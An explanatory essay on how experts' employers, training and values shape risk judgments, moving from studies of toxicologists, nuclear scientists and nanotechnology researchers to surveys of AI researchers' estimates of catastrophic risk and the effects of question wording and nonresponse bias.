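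In another part of the Canadian and British surveys, everyone received the same table of results from four studies of rats and mice exposed to an industrial chemical, identified only as "Chemical B". They rated how strongly each study showed that the chemical caused cancer. Eight people in each country agreed with an American government panel on all four studies.

Information alone therefore can't explain why these experts disagreed. Values explained a little of the disagreement. In Canada, four characteristics, including being a woman and thinking nuclear plants very risky, helped predict who would see strong evidence of cancer. Together they accounted for about 16% of the variation in people's judgments.

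Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, put similar questions to 19 senior managers at a major British chemical company. The managers saw less risk than British toxicologists as a whole, and their views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government. If most of the managers lacked a toxicologist's training, this suggests that their employer influenced their judgments. But government toxicologists held similar views despite having a different employer, and only the academic toxicologists differed.

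People who decide whether a chemical can be sold may get used to accepting small risks, while academics rarely have to make such decisions. Selection probably also plays a role, since someone who thought the company's products were dangerous would probably not have risen to senior management. 19 people from one company are too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Nuclear waste

The best attempt to separate the effect of experts' employers from that of their training concerned nuclear waste. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

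Scientists' risk judgments also varied by employer. Those at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those working as business consultants or for federal organizations or private research laboratories. This difference was independent of field, so it can't simply be due to universities employing more biologists.

Federal scientists were on the same side as the consultants, so the split was not between public and private employers. The federal government produced much of the waste in dispute and had to find somewhere to put it, while state and local governments had to answer to the people who lived nearby. These different responsibilities may explain the split, although the survey did not test this.

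*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, appears to describe the same sample. The scientists belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and lived in Colorado or New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. The response rates were 67% and 75%, about twice those of the Canadian and British toxicology surveys. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, paid for the work.

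The researchers asked other groups the same questions. About 25% of the scientists saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in storing nuclear waste permanently, compared with 35% of members of business associations, 56% of the general public and 69% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The business people saw more risk than the scientists did, so being in business did not in itself make people relaxed about nuclear waste. Most of these business people probably had no stake in nuclear power.

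The political scientists Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that prior values explain much of the disagreement. They suggested that some elite groups' worry about new technologies is partly a stand-in for a wider criticism of American society. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists. This is evidence against a simple left–right explanation of scientists' judgments, but narrower values, such as the life scientists' concern for consent, could still play a part.

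Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed scientists only once, so their results can't show whether scientists saw less risk after joining a federal laboratory or joined because they already saw little risk.

### Developers and hazard researchers

Research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, compares people by the work they do instead of who employs them. Maria Powell interviewed 20 scientists at an American research university, including "upstream" scientists, who develop the materials, and "downstream" scientists, who might study their effects on health. Most of the upstream scientists saw no new or substantial risks, while most of the downstream scientists worried about unforeseen risks.

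According to *The larger world of nano* in Physics Today, nanotechnology developers were frustrated that the public saw the technology as new and therefore risky. They had worked on it for years and did not see why people were singling it out. Slovic's work on familiarity would predict this reaction.

In *Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, the anthropologists Johansson and Boholm (2017) found a similar split between nanoscientists and toxicologists. One of them spent two years among scientists and interviewed 51 nanoscientists in Sweden, and 23 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists in California. Both groups had the same standards for laboratory safety. But the nanoscientists, who developed the materials, spoke of them with affection and played down the risks, while the toxicologists stressed that the materials were unpredictable and thought some could be highly dangerous.

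All of these people worked at universities, so the type of employer can't explain the difference, but training and the job itself can. Powell's explanation was that developers see themselves as agents of progress and hazard researchers as defenders of public health. Their interests also differ, since a developer's career depends on the material being useful, while a toxicologist can win funding more easily if the hazard looks worth studying.

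In 2010, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues tested the split on a larger scale by asking 404 experts in the United States and Canada whether the benefits of nanotechnology outweigh its risks (*Scientists versus Regulators*, 2014).

| Group | People | Benefits outweigh risks | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 180 | 81% | 61% | 11% |
| Health and safety scientists | 121 | 66% | 44% | 16% |
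| Regulators | 103 | 58% | 28% | 23% |

Most people in every group were favorable. Developers were the most favorable and the least likely to answer "don't know", which Beaudrie and colleagues treat as a rough sign of confidence. If developers count as makers, this is the opposite of what the certainty trough predicts. But the health and safety scientists have a better claim to be the makers of knowledge about the risks, and regulators have a professional reason to avoid taking a position on products they may have to rule on. Only 16% of the developers responded, compared with about a third of the other groups, so the most enthusiastic developers may be overrepresented.

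Experts who saw more risk in other technologies, such as nuclear power, also tended to see more in nanotechnology. So did those who wanted more precautionary regulation, though they may have wanted it because they already saw a danger.

Developers sometimes worry about their own technology. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* describes a survey of 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists and engineers, who were more concerned than the public about effects on health and the environment. The lead author, Dietram Scheufele, explained that they were saying "we don't know" because nobody had done the research, rather than reporting problems. Since their worry came from uncertainty, they might not have given a high estimate of the risk if asked.

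Scientists were also divided over uncertainty when judging genetically modified crops. Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, interviewed 62 scientists using Q-methodology. In this method, people sort statements by how much they agree with them, and a statistical procedure groups people who sorted them similarly. Two groups covered 92% of the sample. One was moderately negative about the crops and emphasized how much was unknown. The other was positive and saw no risks unique to GM crops.

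Kvakkestad (2010), in *Institutions and GMOs*, reports that training, funding and place of employment were all strongly associated with a scientist's group. The study is too small to show which mattered most. It covered three disciplines, two types of employer and two sources of funding, or 12 combinations, with about five scientists in each on average. Some combinations were probably rare, such as an industry scientist with only public funding. Kvakkestad recommends that governments consult several disciplines about new technologies and take the scientists' backgrounds into account, which is sensible whichever factor is responsible.

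### What carries over to AI

The nanotechnology studies give a reason not to sort AI experts only by employer. Within one company, AI safety researchers resemble downstream scientists, while researchers who make models more capable resemble upstream ones. If these two groups disagree as much as the developers and toxicologists did, a single average for "frontier company researchers" would depend mostly on how many of each answered the survey.

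The industry toxicologists saw less danger than academics did in the kind of product their employers made. This pattern may not hold for AI, since some of the loudest warnings about it come from people at the companies that build it. Either their incentives are different or something else outweighs them.

The evidence is also much thinner for an AI catastrophe, because AI experts have evidence about how models behave but no past catastrophes to count. Nuclear experts had decades of experience with radiation, and toxicologists had animal tests and could measure people's exposure to a chemical. Even so, almost none of the toxicologists agreed with the government panel on all four studies of Chemical B.

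Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. If that is right, values and workplace could affect estimates of catastrophic risk from AI more than they affected judgments about chemicals. Forecasts of sea-level rise are perhaps a closer comparison, because they also concern a future that nobody has observed. Johansson and Boholm cite research in which experts' probabilities for sea-level rise depended partly on the methods they chose and on whether they were optimists or pessimists.

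None of the surveys shows which group was right. If experts' judgments differ by affiliation, at least one group is wrong, but it could as easily be the academics as industry. Later studies of exposed people can sometimes settle the question for a chemical, but the only result anyone could observe for human extinction is that it has not happened yet.

Dread and familiarity should also affect judgments of AI. Human extinction is about as dreadful as a hazard can be, and advanced AI is unfamiliar to most people, so from Slovic's work we would expect the public to rate the risk high and people who use AI every day to rate it lower.

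Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) similarly propose in *Are the robots taking over?* that people's closeness to AI helps determine how threatening they find it. They expect people who use AI regularly and understand its limits to be less likely to see it as an existential threat. They did not test this, and say their article "did not rely on any datasets". They cite a finding that regular users of generative AI are almost twice as likely as non-users to be optimistic about it, but this may be because optimists are more willing to use it. Their proposal also concerns the general public, not experts.

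## What do surveys find when AI experts are grouped by workplace?

Surveys of AI experts have found smaller differences between workplaces than the surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists did. Researchers in industry and at universities are about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry, and experts in different professions make similar forecasts of AI progress. But few of the industry experts in these surveys work at frontier companies, so the surveys could miss a gap between frontier researchers and everyone else.

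### Forecasts of mass death

The most precisely defined forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. About once a month, it surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. The institute chose 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

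Respondents to the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period (more than 800 million at today's population). The table combines the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). "Slow" progress means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. "Rapid" means it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

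| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a catastrophe of the same size from any cause a 4.2% chance of happening by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100. These medians cover all the experts, so they don't show how the estimates vary by workplace.

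The panel's estimates are far below those of some company researchers. Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. The median LEAP expert puts the chance of a much smaller loss of life by 2050 at 2%, and at only 5% in the rapid scenario, so expecting faster progress can't explain the whole difference. Someone with Hubinger's estimate probably also thinks that people are more likely to lose control of AI, or that losing control would kill more people.

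The LEAP question counts deaths, so it excludes a permanent loss of control that killed nobody. It also excludes deaths spread over several decades. Some forecasters doubted that a disaster would reach the 10% threshold because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

Forecasts are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. LEAP participants also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In research described by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. A catastrophe in that study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses,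 or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

The superforecasters, who are generalists whose reputations don't depend on AI, gave the highest figure for the smaller disaster, so concern about harm on that scale isn't limited to people with careers in AI. The public gave the lowest figure. Slovic's work on dread and unfamiliarity suggests the opposite would happen, but his participants rated how risky a hazard is, and people can fear something without thinking it probable.

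### Four kinds of expert

LEAP sorts its experts into computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and staff at policy think tanks. Over the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that these groups differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The questions covered how fast AI will improve and spread, which is only part of what determines a p(doom) estimate. If the four groups expect similar progress but differ in their estimates of catastrophe, the difference must come mostly from their beliefs about how well AI can be controlled and how much harm a failure would do.

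For example, respondents to the second wave, in August and September 2025, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. The four groups of experts, the superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. Individual experts differed far more, with a quarter giving at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

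Agreement between workplaces is weak evidence that a forecast is right, because the groups saw much of the same public evidence and could all be wrong. If AI solved one of the problems by 2027, that alone wouldn't show that the forecasts were bad, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Some forecasters also gave low probabilities because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and award.

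LEAP's groups also don't correspond exactly to workplaces. In a post introducing the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 54 of the 68 economists and 41 of the 76 computer scientists are professors. Comparing these two groups therefore mainly compares their fields.

The industry group is the most misleading about closeness. Only 20 of its 76 members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. In the second wave, 57 industry professionals answered, including about 15 from the five companies if their share stayed the same. Even if all 15 had given higher answers than the other 42, the median, which is the 29th-lowest answer, would still have come from someone outside the five companies. Frontier researchers could therefore hold very different views from the rest of industry and barely move the industry median.

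### Who gives the widest ranges?

The certainty trough concerns how sure each person is, and LEAP measures this for some questions. When the answer is a quantity, such as the percentage of American electricity that AI will use in 2030, each forecaster gives a middle estimate, a low number with a 25% chance that the truth is lower, and a high number with a 25% chance that the truth is higher. The further apart the low and high numbers are, the less sure the forecaster is.

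The Millennium Prize question, like a question about catastrophe, was about whether an event would happen. For that question, the second-wave report shows only how people's single probability estimates varied from person to person. If the ninth wave handled catastrophe the same way, two experts who both answered 2% would look identical, even if one was much surer than the other.

For the questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in forecasts into uncertainty within each person and disagreement between people. The standard version of this calculation is:

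total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's central estimates

In a made-up example, one expert expects AI to use 5% of electricity and another expects 9%. Each forecast has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 percentage points, so its variance is 2², or 4. The two central estimates are each 2 points from their average of 7%, so the variance between them is also 4. Half of the total variance of 8 therefore comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between the experts. In the LEAP experts' real forecasts, 49% of the variation was within people and 51% was between them.

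The typical LEAP expert is quite unsure, but the 49% covers all the experts together. Testing for the trough would require comparing how wide the experts' personal ranges are in each group, on the same question. If the trough exists, the people closest to the evidence should give the widest ranges, and who is closest depends on the question. Someone who plans data centers is probably closer to the evidence on electricity use than someone who trains models, while an economist may be closer than either of them to the evidence on investment.

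### Naming one main worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) ran a survey that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They deliberately did not ask for probabilities because, they argue, surveys of predictions hide the variety and uncertainty among researchers.

The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed 4,260 responses, 77% from people who worked at universities or research organizations and 23% from people in industry or the public sector.

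The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The responses it analyzed equal 4.3% of the number invited, close to the 4% cited in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which criticizes the survey's method. AI Impacts is not neutral, since it runs a rival survey of AI researchers that, unlike this one, asks for probabilities. But with so few replies, people who enjoy arguing about AI may be overrepresented.

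The open question drew answers from 3,718 people. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control (whether AI systems will act in line with human values and stay under human control) came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure as a corrective to the focus on extinction in AI safety.

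That figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It used about 50 categories and spread fears about advanced AI over five of them: existential risk, alignment, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). These add up to 12%, though the true share is probably a little lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. When the categories about how people use AI are also merged, nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about what people do with AI therefore outnumber worries about advanced AI itself by about two to one, or by about seven to one if only the existential risk category counts as the latter.

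The share of researchers who named extinction as their main worry, 3.4%, also doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who agrees with LEAP's median of 5% by 2100 might still name misinformation because it is already happening. Another might put the chance of extinction at 0.5% and still name extinction because nothing else would be as bad.

### Firms and universities

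Ananya Karanam did most of the sorting and wrote about it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* for Responsible AI UK, a research program. Karanam reports that the proportion naming existential risk was similar in academia and industry. The table shows this and other comparisons from the survey.

| Answer | Firms | Universities or other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about existential risk | about 3% | about 3% |
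| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work | 43% | 47% |

The match on existential risk is based on few people. If respondents in industry and the public sector answered the open question as often as everyone else, about 850 of them did, and 3% of 850 is around 26 people. With so few, chance could hide a real difference of about one percentage point in either direction. Even a gap that small could mean that researchers in one sector are a third more likely to name existential risk than those in the other.

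Chance could also explain the gap on jobs, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap on hype. The hype gap fits what MacKenzie found among missile engineers, because people who build a product know where it falls short of the advertising. But the "hype" category is hard to interpret. One respondent in it complained that people either overhype AI or see it as "an evil in and of itself", so some of these respondents may think the public exaggerates the dangers too.

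Company staff were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. As with the industry toxicologists, people whose employers sell the product seem more relaxed about it. Similarly, almost nobody at a company named environmental damage, which is one of the harms that AI companies impose on others. Yet similar proportions in every sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. University researchers are therefore not much more trusting of outsiders' judgment than company staff are.

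Beliefs about where the technology is heading made a bigger difference than workplace. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have understood it differently. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. These percentages look too low to cover both categories, unless most people who named one also named the other, so they may refer to only one.

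The pattern was reversed for hype, which was named by only 2% of those who think AGI is inevitable, compared with 10% of those who don't. This makes sense, because people who doubt that AI will become very capable have little reason to fear losing control of it and more reason to be annoyed by grand claims. But those who think AGI is inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so believing in AGI seems to raise both hopes and fears.

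The survey can't show whether someone fears extinction because they expect AGI or came to expect AGI by reading arguments about extinction.

### Does distance lend enchantment in AI?

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues shows that researchers have many different worries. They conclude instead that their results support Collins's idea that "distance lends enchantment", because "there is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". An earlier report from the same project, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), put the finding better when it concluded that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

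The variety of answers in a group doesn't show how uncertain its members are. If five researchers each name a different main worry and are all sure of their answers, the group is as varied as it could be, but nobody in it is uncertain. If all five are instead torn between the same five worries, with misinformation slightly ahead, they will all write "misinformation", and the survey will record perfect agreement among people who are very unsure. A survey that takes one answer from each person captures only the second part of the variance formula, the disagreement between people.

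O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the researchers' varied answers with a public debate dominated by a few technology leaders and prominent scientists. Many of those people are also close to the technology, so the comparison isn't really one of distance. Amodei runs a frontier company, and Hinton helped invent the methods it uses. The contrast may have more to do with whose views get reported, since journalists seek out people with strong views, while a survey also reaches those with mild ones.

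The answers to one question point against the hypothesis. When asked about the use of people's work as training data, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. Beaudrie and colleagues treated "don't know" as a rough sign of low confidence in their study of nanotechnology. By that measure the outsiders were less certain, though many may never have thought about the question, which is different from weighing the evidence and remaining in doubt.

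None of this shows the hypothesis is false. Outsiders who rely on AI may well be surer of it than the researchers who build it. The best way to find out may be the kind of forecasting survey that O'Donovan and colleagues distrust, provided each person gives a range as well as a best guess.

### Experts compared with the public

Two other surveys show how closeness to AI in general affects people's views, though they provide less evidence about employers. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a study of 2,352 AI scientists in 2025. They used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and compared the scientists with the public. The table gives the results as O'Donovan and colleagues report them.

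| View of AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, so people who say in a survey that the benefits outweigh the risks may still think the risks are large. In the University College London survey, 87% of researchers thought that the benefits at least balance the risks, but some of them may see very large risks and even larger benefits. Ambivalence also isn't the same as uncertainty, since a person can be quite sure that a technology is both useful and dangerous.

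The survey of scientists based in the United States may predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because an earlier thesis, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), seems to describe the same study. The thesis found that scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk in AI, but that scientists saw more benefit. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise found more agreement about harms than about benefits. Researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms, but 36% of the public thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers.

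Bao, Calice and Brossard looked for links between scientists' views and their political ideology, their deference to scientific authority and the news they follow. They sampled scientists with articles in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. O'Donovan and colleagues chose a different source because researchers outside universities often use it, so the Bao study probably includes fewer company staff than theirs.

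In a report published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. Optimism about AI's general effects is weak evidence of how someone judges catastrophic risk, because a person may expect AI to improve medicine and still put the chance of disaster at 5%. The experts' support for more regulation suggests that most of them don't regard AI as harmless.

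### How large are the gaps?

AI researchers at firms and at universities differ by far fewer percentage points than toxicologists do, but the format of the questions exaggerates the contrast. When people can name any worry they like, few answers reach even 10%, so no gap could be as large as the 27 points that separated American toxicologists in industry and at universities. Ratios are a fairer comparison, and the ratios for the two fields are not so different. University toxicologists were 2.2 times as likely as industry toxicologists to agree that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans, and AI researchers at firms were about 1.75 times as likely as others to name hype as a worry.

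The question about permission to use training data is closer in format to the toxicology questions. Employers also have a direct stake in it, since requiring permission would cost AI companies a great deal. Yet the gap was only 4 points, less than half the smallest gap on the toxicologists' cancer question. That is fairly good evidence that working at a firm had little effect on this view.

The surveys found no clear gap between industry and universities on catastrophic risk, but the University College London team asked only for people's main worry. LEAP's four groups had similar expectations of AI progress. The larger differences are between people who think AGI is inevitable and those who don't, and between individuals in the same broad category. For example, a quarter of LEAP's experts expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040,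 while another quarter expect less than 10%.

Opinion may also have moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Its question was different, so the result can't show how far opinion has shifted, but it is a reason not to treat the 2024 answers as current.

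The most relevant comparison is between frontier companies and all other workplaces. The "firm" category in the University College London survey could include both frontier companies and businesses that use AI to inspect machine parts. To detect an effect of working at a frontier company, a survey would have to recruit far more people from the leading companies than LEAP's 20 or so and report their answers separately.

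## How much do question wording and recruitment change the answer?

In the University College London survey, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. In another large survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Both results can be true because the first counts main worries and the second is a median probability estimate. The table shows invented answers from ten researchers.

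| Researcher | Chance of extinction | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | misinformation |
| B | 0.5% | jobs |
| C | 1% | misuse |
| D | 2% | bias |
| E | 5% | misinformation |
| F | 5% | military use |
| G | 5% | jobs |
| H | 10% | misuse |
| I | 10% | misinformation |
| J | 30% | extinction |

The fifth and sixth of the ten answers are both 5%, so the median probability of extinction is 5%. Only J names extinction as the top worry. If J came to worry more about surveillance, the share naming extinction would fall from 10% to zero without changing the median. If everyone halved their probability instead, the median would fall to 2.5%, and J could still name extinction. A journalist could accurately report either that few of these researchers worry most about extinction or that the typical one gives it a 5% chance.

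### The 2023 survey

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round. The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 20,066 email addresses. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. A trial had shown that payment increased the number of replies, so the team offered everyone $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

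Respondents were first asked to assume that someone would build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each person also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

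| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

For the first question the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

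These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads it, said in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since.

Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% said faster progress would. The survey that Sandle reported found a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI, though the 2023 question covered all AI progress and offered no option to stop.

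### Small changes in wording

The second question in the table describes a narrower event than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people could also use AI to cause it deliberately. A consistent person can't give the narrower event a higher probability, yet the median answer to the second question was twice as high.

Most people answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, which explains much of the doubling in the median. When 47% of a group answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, and when 51% do, it is 10%. Chance alone could produce that four-point difference between groups of this size. Naming a cause may also raise estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

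Asking respondents to divide 100 points among possible outcomes had a larger effect. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first extinction question, although both samples came from the same pool of people. Answers to the outcomes question should have been higher, because it assumes that someone builds extremely capable machines, and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction. They were probably lower because respondents also had to assign points to good outcomes. Someone who faces a single blank box and has no idea what to write may put 50%.

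Wording also changed how soon respondents expected powerful AI. Their combined forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The half of respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away. The half who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. Any estimate of catastrophe by a given date has the same problem, because it depends on when powerful AI arrives.

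The most extreme case comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which a change of wording altered estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). A change that large would reduce 5% to about one in 15 million. The estimates came from college graduates, not AI experts, and Grace and colleagues explain that they were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

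So some AI researchers may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Grace and colleagues reply that researchers' training in numbers may protect them from this error, and that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher figures. But people may think about AI risk a lot because they already believe it is high, which weakens the second reply.

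Question wording distorts comparisons between workplaces less, as long as everyone answers the same question. Industry and university researchers both gave a median probability of 5% to extinction and 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median of 12.75% to an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10% among academics. But because so many people answer exactly 5%, two groups can share that median and still differ considerably. For example, if 45% of one group and 25% of another gave at least 10%, both medians could be 5%.

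Other characteristics made more difference than workplace. The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who did so in Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

### Who answers

Even a well-worded survey can mislead if people with certain opinions reply more often. Suppose 300 of 1,000 invited researchers put the risk at 10% or more. If 20% of them reply but only 10% of the other 700 do, the survey gets 60 replies from the first group and 70 from the second. About 46% of respondents would then put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 30% of all the researchers invited.

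More generally, if the worried answer twice as often as everyone else:

reported share = 2 × true share / (1 + true share)

By this formula, the 47% who gave a probability of at least 10% on the first extinction question would correspond to a true share of about 31%. The error never exceeds about 17 percentage points, but small shares nearly double. A true share of 1.7% naming extinction as their main worry would appear as 3.4%, the figure in the University College London survey.

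The 5% median in the AI Impacts survey could be sensitive to who replied. In that survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, only half of the profession would hold it. If they were any more likely than that to reply, the true median would be below 5%.

Differences in who replies can also create a gap between workplaces. Suppose 30% of researchers are worried at both companies and universities. If worried researchers at universities reply twice as often as their unworried colleagues, but both groups reply equally often at companies, the survey will show 46% worried at universities and 30% at companies. This might happen if worried company staff avoid outside surveys because they fear trouble with their employer. This 16-point gap would be as large as the one between university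 and industry toxicologists in Canada.

Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had replied to their survey and 589 who hadn't, to check for differences between the groups. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Neither gap should affect the overall median much, since industry researchers had the same median as academics and seniority made little difference. But the team could look up only people's jobs and publications, so it couldn't check whether nonrespondents held different opinions.

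AI Impacts has several reasons to think that worried people did not dominate the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5%, and they had no obvious reason to take part because of their views on extinction.

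This last point is good evidence that activists did not flood the survey, but it is weaker evidence against the opposite problem, that people who find the subject silly may decline to take part. Grace knows of a few such cases, and a very small informal poll suggested that they could make up about 10% of nonrespondents, though she doubts the true figure is so high. Even at 10%, the median would not fall below 5%. If all of these people would have answered below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resemble the people who replied, about 53% of all the researchers the team reached would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

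### Funders and guesswork

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He thought that many took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built.

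Dietterich is right about the question on long-run outcomes, but the three extinction questions do not include that assumption, and their medians were at least as high. The order of the questions may be a more serious problem. Everyone had given a number for "extremely bad" outcomes before reaching an extinction question, and people like to be consistent. The four similar medians therefore do not independently confirm the same result.

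Other critics object to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy supports effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please its funders. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

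This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate distortion. The interests of funders and researchers more plausibly affect which questions get asked. AI Impacts wanted to know about extinction and asked for its probability, while the University College London team thought extinction got too much attention and asked for a single main worry. Each question was likely to make its team's own concern look reasonable.

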